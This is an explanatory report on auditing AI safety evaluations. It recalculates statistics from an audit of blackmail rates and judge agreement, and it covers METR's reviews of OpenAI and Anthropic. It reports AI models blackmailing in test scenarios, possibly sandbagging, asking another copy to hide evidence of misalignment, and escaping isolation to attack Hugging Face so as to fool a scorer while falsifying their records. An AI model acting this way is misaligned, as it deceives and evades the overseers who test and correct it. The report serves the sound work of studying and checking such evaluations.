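2. Identify the exact model and its host. One model name can cover several numerical precisions and filters, so the record should include the host, the precision and the model identifier that came back with each answer. Agarwal logged the identifiers. But he reached DeepSeek V4 Pro through OpenRouter and doesn't name the hosting company that answered.

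3. Record the prompts, the sampling settings, the reasoning setting and the token budget. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, an Inspect log contains the settings of a run along with each input, output and score. One command exports the configuration to a file, and a second person can feed that file back into Inspect to repeat the run. The file is less useful if the auditor left settings to the provider, as Agarwal did with temperature and reasoning effort in order to measure normal use. If the provider later changes its defaults, the same file will produce a different test. Inspect also keeps the raw requests and replies for only the first few calls to each model, plus any errors, unless the tester asks for all of them.

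4. Reproduce a known score first, as CAISI did before it tested GLM-5.2. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe the rule they used for new tests in Inspect Evals, which was that results should come within 5% of the original ones. Larger gaps were fairly common, because the original testers often hadn't published details such as the temperature. The rule can mislead when a volunteer saves money by running only part of the dataset. With 100 questions and a true score of 80%, chance alone would put a perfect copy more than five points off about a fifth of the time. A bug that costs three points would usually go unnoticed.

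5. Run repeated samples, because the same prompt can get a different answer each time. Abbas and colleagues try 100 questions ten times each to see how much of the variation lies within questions and how much between them. With N questions and K attempts at each, the standard error of the score is √((B + W/K) / N), where W is the variance within questions and B the variance between them. If W is 0.05 and B is 0.15, one attempt at each of 100 questions gives a standard error of 4.5 points. Five attempts give 4.0, and no number of attempts gets it below 3.9, so the tester would do better to add questions. Agarwal got his blackmail figures from 100 attempts at a single scenario, and their margins of error don't cover how K3 would act in a different one.

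6. Check the judge against human labels. People should label answers that the judge passed as well as answers it flagged, without seeing its verdicts. If the judge catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, a true rate p produces a measured rate of sp + f(1 − p). The true rate is therefore (measured rate − f) / (s − f). With s at 90% and f at 2%, a measured blackmail rate of 4% would correspond to a true rate of only 2.3%. False alarms matter a great deal when the behaviour is rare. To be fairly sure that f is below 1%, an auditor needs about 300 harmless transcripts without a single false alarm.

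7. Compare results with their uncertainty. For two separate sets of runs, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If both models or hosts answered the same questions, Abbas and colleagues also compare them question by question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Suppose two hosts answer the same 1,000 questions and score 85% and 83%. Treated as separate samples, they have a difference with a 95% interval of −1.2 to 5.2 points. But if they got different results on only 60 questions, and the better host was right on 40 of those, the paired interval is 0.5 to 3.5 points.

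8. Publish the logs, including those of failed runs, and keep corrections visible. UK AISI's *inspect log* documents a command that drops an answer from the results but keeps its earlier score and records who dropped it and why. The auditor should also publish a fixed copy, because people can overwrite files in ordinary online storage.

Inspect lets people read someone else's log without running any code the log refers to. UK AISI's *inspect score* warns that rescoring does run such code, so a reviewer should rescore only logs she trusts, or use an isolated machine. Whoever writes a log controls every field in it, so a tidy log doesn't prove that the runs took place. Inspect stores the provider's identifier for many requests. If Moonshot keeps matching records, it could use these identifiers to find out which blank answers its filter caused.

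### Recalculating the blackmail results

K3 resorted to blackmail in 4 of 100 runs at Moonshot and 22 of 100 at Together, a difference of 18 points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.04 × 0.96/100 + 0.22 × 0.78/100), or about 4.6 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval of 9 to 27 points. The interval covers chance variation between runs but not the choice of grader. Agarwal got 26% at Together with his other grader, which would move the interval to about 13 to 31 points.

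A hundred runs are enough to show a difference this large, but they would often miss a smaller one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about this many runs in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For rates of 4% and 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.112 / 0.0016, or about 550 runs per group. With 100 runs per group, the auditor would detect the difference about 22% of the time. If a new version of K3 blackmailed twice as often as the one Agarwal tested at Moonshot, an auditor using the same number of runs as he did would probably miss the change.

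Readers can also recalculate the printed confidence intervals. GPT-4o blackmailed in 13 of 100 runs, and Agarwal gives a 95% interval of 7.1% to 20.7%. His other blackmail intervals match the Clopper–Pearson exact method. For 13 of 100, that method gives a lower end of 7.1%, the true rate at which 13 or more cases would turn up 2.5% of the time. It gives an upper end of 21.2%, the true rate at which 13 or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time, so the printed upper end is half a point too low.

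The biology results contain a larger mistake. Agarwal excluded the 757 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6's provider had blocked, and the model answered 65.1% of the remaining 516 correctly. He reports a confidence interval of 62.4% to 67.7%, which is about right for all 1,273 questions, but the interval for 516 questions is about 61% to 69%. Neither mistake changes a conclusion, and a reader can find both from the published counts without opening a log.

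### Why kappa fails when every label is "yes"

Agarwal labelled 100 transcripts by hand to check the judges that looked for evaluation awareness. The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "yes". Agarwal answered "yes" every time and GPT-5.4 did so 93% of the time, so they agreed on 93% of cases. The agreement expected by chance is also 93%, since 1 × 0.93 + 0 × 0.07 = 0.93, so kappa is zero. Because Agarwal never answered "no", kappa would be zero for any judge that ever did, however good the judge was. For a judge that always answered "yes", the formula would divide zero by zero.

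Agarwal recognised the problem and used a measure that sets chance agreement at 50%. It simplifies to 2pₒ − 1, which gives 2 × 0.93 − 1 = 0.86 for GPT-5.4 and 0.46 for Claude. His arithmetic is correct, but his check included no "no" cases, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored a perfect 1. GPT-4o's transcripts, in which the judges had found no statements about being tested, would probably have supplied the missing cases.

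The two judges can also be compared with each other. GPT-5.4 found a statement in 93 transcripts and Claude found one in 73. They agreed on 72 transcripts: 69 in which both found a statement and three in which neither did. By chance they would have agreed on about 70, so their kappa is only 0.07.

These counts also cast doubt on Agarwal's explanation that the judges missed statements because they read only the first 6,000 characters. If both judges read the same shortened text, any statement that one found was also available to the other. The cutoff could then explain only the three transcripts that both judges missed, and the other 28 misses must have another cause. Elsewhere Agarwal writes that the transcripts were "scanned in full", so a reviewer would have to check the logs to see what each judge received.

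### Missing logs and conflicting numbers

The public repository has question-by-question logs of the answers from GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek on WMDP-bio and on CyberMetric, a test of cybersecurity knowledge, but not of K3's. Agarwal notes this in his methods section, although he also states that all logs, configurations and inputs for the figures are public. Outsiders therefore cannot rescore K3's 88.9% on biology or its 95.5% on cybersecurity, or redraw the charts of those results, from the public logs alone. The biology score matters more, because Agarwal's conclusion about the risk from K3 depends partly on the model's dangerous knowledge.

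The appendix lists the runs he used, and several entries don't match the rest of the audit:

| Test | Main text and figures | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 4% at Moonshot; 22% or 26% at Together, depending on the grader | 22% to 26%, labelled as the spread between the two configurations |
| XSTest | 250 harmless and 250 unsafe prompts; K3 refused 70% and 98% at Moonshot, 4.0% and 86.5% at Together | 1,000 results; 44.177 "unsafe" and 98.000 "safe" |
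| WMDP-bio | 88.9% on 1,273 questions | 89.1% on 6,365 answers |

The blackmail entry is probably just mislabelled, since both of its numbers are Together's. The biology entry has exactly five answers per question, which suggests that Agarwal ran the test five times and that the 88.9% figure comes from one run or from some other way of combining the runs. CyberMetric also has five times as many answers in the appendix as questions.

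The XSTest entry is harder to explain. A thousand results would fit 500 prompts run in each of two configurations, but 44.177 appears nowhere in the figures, and 98 is the refusal rate for unsafe prompts, not safe ones. The 86.5% is also odd, because the nearest possible rates for 250 prompts with one answer each are 86.4% and 86.8%. It would fit 173 refusals out of 200 prompts, or an average over repeated runs.

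The honesty test also needs checking. While searching his logs for signs of interference by OpenAI, Agarwal found 104 errors in the MASK runs and attributed them to a crash in the testing software. He doesn't explain how they affect the scores. If all 104 fell in one run of 1,000 items and each counted as a dishonest answer, that run's score would be about 0.10 too low. That is too small to explain the gap between K3's 0.94 and 0.508, but larger than the gap between K3 at Together and GPT-4o.

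The large difference in blackmail rates holds despite these inconsistencies, but the refusal and knowledge scores are best treated as approximate until someone rescores them. Rescoring K3 on knowledge requires the missing logs.

### Different hosts, different answers

A reviewer can follow every step correctly and still get a different score, often because of the service hosting the model. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared 19 services that run gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the scores in their table range from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points, although their text gives the gap as 12.5. Six services advertised a reduced-precision or faster version of the model, and on average they scored 9 points below the 13 full-precision ones.

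AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 9 or 10 points is about three problems. But the six services also scored 5.5 points lower on MATH-500, a larger set, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Gao and colleagues also compared the services' word probabilities on 1,024 fixed prompts and could tell the reduced-precision versions from the others. They present this as a way to detect undisclosed changes by a host, and it may well work, but the hosts in this comparison had disclosed their changes in the product names.

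Moonshot has had the same trouble with its own models. After it released K2 Thinking, an earlier Kimi model, users complained of strange benchmark scores. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of them had used the wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot set its own service to enforce a temperature of 1.0 whenever the model reasons. It then compared its service with other hosts and found widespread differences, but it gives no figures for them, and it competes with those hosts for customers.

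Moonshot has also published reference scores and tests that let anyone check a host. One is a mathematics test that requires very long answers, because short ones may not reveal faults in a host's memory handling or losses from reduced precision. Such a check would have been useful before the K3 audit. If Moonshot enforces the same temperature for K3 and Together uses a different default, temperature was a fourth difference between Agarwal's two configurations.

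*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts offer different context windows, which limit how much text a model can take in at once. A long agent test that fits within one host's limit may therefore lose its early messages on another host.

A dishonest host could also answer some requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a way to detect this from the text of the answers alone. Changing the temperature or system prompt makes all of an honest host's answers somewhat more or less typical of the advertised model, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that look wrong for that model at any temperature. *API-TAIL* tests the method on 26 honest services and six substitute models, using 143,955 responses.

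Even occasionally substituting another model could distort an audit's results. Suppose a host secretly sent 10% of K3's blackmail runs to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which blackmailed 98% of the time in Agarwal's test. K3's rate would appear to rise from 4% to about 13%. There is no evidence that Moonshot or Together did this.

None of these studies measured blackmail or refusals. A host that loses 9 points on mathematics might behave the same as the others on safety tests, or differ more.

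### Chance and retired models

With a temperature above zero, the model picks each word partly at random, so two runs on the same machine will differ. At zero it always picks the most probable word, but small rounding differences can still change which word that is when two are almost equally likely. The rounding differences depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling at the time. Once one word changes, the rest of the answer may change too. An auditor therefore can't expect to reproduce each answer, only a rate within its margin of error.

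Companies also change and withdraw their models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judge models, left closed models out of its experiments for this reason. It also found that sending them harmful requests often led to suspended accounts, as happened to Agarwal. K3's weights will remain available, but some of his comparison models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are closed, as are his judges. If OpenAI withdraws GPT-5.4, reviewers will have to rescore the old answers with a different judge. They could use the original audit's human labels to compare the new judge with the old one, if the labels include both "yes" and "no". An auditor can avoid the problem by using an open-weight judge and keeping a copy of it.

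### Two judges, two compliance rates

Different judge models can find very different rates of harmful compliance in the same answers. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety tests, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as judges of the same 190 conversation turns, using the same instructions. GPT-4o found full compliance with harmful requests in 12.1% of the turns, and GPT-5.2 in 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o found it and GPT-5.2 did not. If neither judge were systematically stricter, the chance of all 14 going the same way would be about 1 in 8,000. *MUSE* chose GPT-5.2 as its judge, partly because GPT-4o was also one of the models under test. The comparison shows which judge is stricter, but it would take human labels to show which is right.

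*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges against human labels and got worse results. People rated 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under various jailbreak attacks, and four specialised judges matched those ratings little better than chance on average. The test was unusually hard because it included only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so it mostly lacked the clear refusals that judges usually get right. The specialised judges are also older than the models Agarwal used, so the finding doesn't mean that his judges were performing at chance.

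By the study's counts, people judged 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper mistakenly gives that percentage as the share judged harmless.) The researchers suggest multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that people judge harmful. If that share were 22%, a reported success rate of 50% would fall to 11%.

A judge's false flags matter more when an attack is tried many times and counts as a success if any answer is flagged. One attack tested in the study allows up to 10,000 attempts per request. Over that many attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Repeated sampling makes an average score more precise, but it can make a score that counts any flagged answer as a success meaningless unless people read the flagged answers.

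### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same day

The software around a model can matter even more than the host or the judge. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model wrote down. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that the model didn't lose track of them.

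The two scores also come from different reasoning settings, since Astra got 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives enough results to compare the harnesses at the same effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

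At maximum reasoning effort, the choice of harness changes the score by about 36 points. Changing the effort affects the score greatly with the standard harness and hardly at all with the adapter. A tester who varied the effort with only one of the harnesses could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how much effort matters.

Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. The Next Web admits that it made the same mistake. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

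OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, and it had rebuilt the harness on its own software, so other details may have changed too. But ARC Prize later saw a similar effect in its own tests of Astra, which makes OpenAI's explanation more credible.

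### What openness costs

Publishing a test's prompts risks contamination, because a model that has seen them may remember the answers and recognise the test. K3 often used the term "agentic misalignment" in Agarwal's transcripts, so it had evidently been exposed to the study by Lynch and colleagues, though possibly through articles about it rather than the released prompts. A model with internet access may also look up the answers during the test. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports a security company's disputed claim that K3 downloaded a benchmark's public files during a test and searched them for solutions.

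Published material can also help people misuse models. A log of successful jailbreaks may include both working attacks and dangerous answers, and some testing software carries a similar risk. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, released tools for measuring what open-weight models can do without their safeguards. They argue that bad actors can already remove these safeguards easily, so keeping such tools secret would probably achieve little. That argument is much weaker for a new jailbreak that works on a closed model.

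The usual remedy for contamination is a held-out test set. The auditor publishes some prompts and keeps others of the same kind private. If the two sets are equally difficult and a model does much better on the public prompts, it may have been trained on them. But outsiders can't rerun the private part, as with CAISI's hijacking and biology tests.

An auditor who sends private prompts to a closed model gives them to the company that runs it. Abbas and colleagues note that there is no standard way to give researchers access to private test sets without risking contamination, and they propose a trusted central system. In the meantime, an auditor can replace her private prompts regularly and publish the old ones with their logs. She can also publish a hash of the private file with her results. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so readers could later confirm that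 the prompts she releases are the ones she used.

An auditor can publish logs that give the settings, the scores and the reason each response ended for every run, along with the full text of the harmless answers. She can mark where she removed dangerous answers and show those only to a vetted reviewer.

Agarwal did not publish a WMDP-bio log for one of the four models. The risk of contamination or misuse is not a good reason to leave it out, because the questions are already online, the answers are multiple-choice, and he published the same kind of log for the other three.

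## METR's reviews of evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic kept private

Some evidence about a model's safety exists only inside the company that made it, such as how often staff caught the model misbehaving or whether they penalised it in training for writing down bad intentions. METR has been trying to audit such evidence at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025. It has asked for written assurances, reviewed the companies' methods and arguments, and examined OpenAI's records after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

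### Written assurances from OpenAI

A model that scores low on a test of dangerous abilities may lack those abilities, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can look for sandbagging in the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is good evidence only if the developer hasn't trained the model to make it look innocent.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, it asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist" of statements about the model and its training. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to produce a model that could automate AI research or keep itself running without human help. The public version of the evaluation omits some details and the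 exact wording of the checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. METR staff member Sato listed these redactions and wrote that none affected the conclusions.

METR disclosed more about such assurances in November 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR then argued from that measurement to a public conclusion about risk. In outline, the argument runs:

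| Premise | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. The model's time horizon is about 2 hours 42 minutes. | Observed in METR's own tests (95% interval: 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) |
| 2. No known technique would make the model much more capable. | Partly observed: OpenAI's own agent software did worse than METR's. Partly attested: OpenAI stated that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. |
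| 3. The model did not underperform on purpose. | Partly observed: METR found no sign of it in 81 transcripts. Partly attested: OpenAI stated that it had not suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. |
| 4. OpenAI's models will stay below a time horizon of 20 hours for the next six months. | Assumed: past growth continues, without a breakthrough or an exceptional increase in computing power. OpenAI gave METR confidential information about this estimate. |
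| 5. Models below 20 hours cannot make AI research ten times faster or survive on their own against people trying to stop them. | Assumed: METR's judgement, from how earlier models performed in real work |
| Conclusion: the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's models over the next six months is very low. | Depends on all five premises |

METR reached the fourth premise by extrapolating from OpenAI's past progress, allowing for the company having equally capable models in-house 60 days before release. Only 2.5% of its simulated projections exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR raised the ceiling to 20 hours to cover other ways of making the projection. The fifth premise is based partly on the fact that, to make researchers ten times faster, AI would have to cut the time people spend on the work to a tenth. METR thinks that in some areas people would need longer than that just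 to review and correct the code.

The evidence for the third premise is weak, as METR acknowledges. Only 31 of the 81 transcripts came from tests of ability, and 11 of those came from an earlier version of the model. The software that checked the transcripts for sandbagging had caught 79% of artificial examples in a previous trial. METR finds it more reassuring that the score fitted the trend and agreed with other benchmarks, since a model hiding a great deal of ability would probably have fallen short of both.

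METR states that it assumed OpenAI's assurances were true and did not verify them. It had little time to question them, because OpenAI answered the most critical questions on November 10 and METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report four days later. If the assurance about training was wrong, the clean transcripts would be much weaker evidence, though the agreement with other benchmarks would remain.

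By June 2026, the first premise of such an argument had become hard to establish. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI updated its answers to METR's questions. But METR detected more cheating by the model than by any public model it had tested with the same software. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an upper limit of 11,400 hours.

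METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Because METR could measure less for itself, it relied more on the company's numbers to reach this conclusion.

METR was also somewhat reassured by the incidents of misbehaviour that OpenAI shared with it, which included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that a company able to catch and report this would probably catch worse. That inference is weak, because a monitor can catch clumsy deception but miss careful deception. METR acknowledges this, writing that it may worry more if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It adds that ordinary testing before release could not determine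 whether they had.

### A review of how OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In a method review, reviewers check whether a company's test could have found the danger. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone could make it with further training. OpenAI reports in the model card that it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version stayed below the "High" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging dangerous abilities.

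OpenAI showed outside reviewers an early draft of its paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial on another model, o4-mini, and met with them to answer questions. But it limited METR to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR (2025) did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

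METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a small error in ProtocolQA could have affected whether a model counted as High. OpenAI fixed faults in ProtocolQA, retested all the models on it, and added biology procedures with deliberate errors to the training data.

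According to its model card, OpenAI adopted nine recommendations. METR's breakdown adds up to eight, plus one that it considers only partly addressed, which may explain the difference. That one, which asked what scores would lead OpenAI to classify a model as High, is the most important for checking the conclusion. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't show METR the thresholds or explain how it had registered them.

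METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities, but not whether the results fell below a threshold OpenAI had set in advance. It considered that OpenAI had implemented five of the six urgent recommendations. Its review gives more support to the way OpenAI trained and tested the model than to the conclusion that the model was not High.

### Anthropic's case that sabotage was unlikely

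Anthropic let METR examine the whole argument of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In it, Anthropic claimed that its deployed models posed a very low, though not fully negligible, risk of taking misaligned actions on their own that lead to catastrophe. For instance, a model might deliberately do poor safety research or tamper with its successors' training data. Anthropic gave three general reasons for thinking that Claude Opus 4 would not succeed at such sabotage: it was unreliable at complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

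METR began reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report on August 20, 2025 and published its review on October 28. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the private material METR received: the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the model's alignment, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. Anthropic also let METR speak to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

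Anthropic filled in an assurance checklist too. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that it had not trained the model to hide an ability, that it had not rewarded reasoning for looking acceptable to people, and that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen. METR also asked for Anthropic's employees to be allowed to read the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was false a chance to object.

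METR then tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single employee can know only part of how a company trained a model.

METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that it put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. This matters because penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning may teach it to leave them out of the reasoning while still acting on them.

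A large company can be wrong about its own training, and nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. METR discovered the error only because it asked twice. Three weeks after publishing this review, METR accepted a comparable assurance from OpenAI about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without verifying it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but it had three significant disagreements with the argument:

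- Opus 4 might conceal bad goals without having to think about it in writing, so clean reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed.
- The model might recognise tests without mentioning them, and Anthropic overstated how far it could rule out an effect on its alignment results.
- Anthropic had not explained how difficult it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data at the company.

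Two of these disagreements weaken the evidence about Opus 4's goals and honesty, so METR's agreement depends heavily on the model's limited abilities and on experience with earlier models. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had dealt with some of the original issues, and METR had added new ones.

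Readers have to trust METR on what Anthropic redacted, which included details of how the company trains models and filters their data. METR judged that Anthropic had good reasons for the redactions, and that only those about the differences between models were material to its assessment. Partly because of this private information, METR agreed that the report's reasoning also covered Opus 4.1. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, so it had to trust them.

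### Wider access, and more redactions

METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's arguments in 2026, both about Claude Opus 4.6. For a new sabotage report, METR (2026) published reviews of the February 11 version and the March 3 revision, again after seeing an unredacted text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the evidence in the March version as generally clear but needing more analysis in some places.

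Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR took into account five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published the original and updated reviews with an appendix on how they differ, so readers can see whether METR's opinion changed.

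Between February and March 2026, METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk that AI agents working inside them would deliberately cause harm. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which private evidence METR could disclose. According to METR, the companies "had no editorial control". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the start that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

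METR could not give readers the same assurance about its next assessment. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the commentator thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

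METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch published in German translation as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR admits that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence allowed several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it.

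Deutschlandfunk Nova's *KI beschleunigt ihre eigene Entwicklung* reported that Anthropic had revised the content of the assessment. METR's summary describes redactions but no changes to its conclusions.

### The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which agents attack flawed software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their results on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

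They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to the attack. OpenAI had requested the last question.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those 700 were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They expected it to read the record of their actions, but OpenAI had never set it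 up to do so.

#### What OpenAI showed the investigators

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would tend to miss agents that exchanged messages but never joined the attack. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and for the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

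They also got the messages themselves and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated.

OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators could not prove this, but they tested whether the set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If they had traced 98 messages, for example, the true share could have been as low as 93%. Even so, the test is better evidence than an assurance, because it would probably have revealed a large gap in what OpenAI supplied.

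The agents had also interfered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of what an agent had done. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they acknowledge they could have missed less obvious ones. Before OpenAI copied the messages on July 20, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held them, so they may have been able to change or delete some. The investigators think this is unlikely.

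#### An analysis by the same model

Many of the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for this work. They report that the model made errors they did not notice for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

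The main counts are fairly safe from this problem because they come from messages and timestamps as well as the model's summaries. The account of the agents' motives is less secure because it depends more on which passages GPT-5.6 Sol selected and how it described them.

#### What the investigation left out

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation did neither. Its terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, and a breach of the company's own systems that continued after July 13. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not confirm its claims.

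OpenAI later said in a presentation that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. METR's post of June 26, which gave a reassuring view of OpenAI's monitoring, does not mention message boards. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI had missed them, had noticed them without telling METR, or had told METR in confidence. The first would mean that OpenAI's monitoring was weaker than METR thought, and the second that its disclosure to METR was less complete than METR thought.

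### Who controls the published text

METR's agreements gave the developers different powers over what it published:

| Review | What the developer could do | What changed before publication, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Review the text | Some details came out, including the wording of the checklist |
| gpt-oss (October 2025) | Review and approve the text | One reference to a confidential draft came out |
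| Anthropic's sabotage report (October 2025) | Review the text | Nothing |
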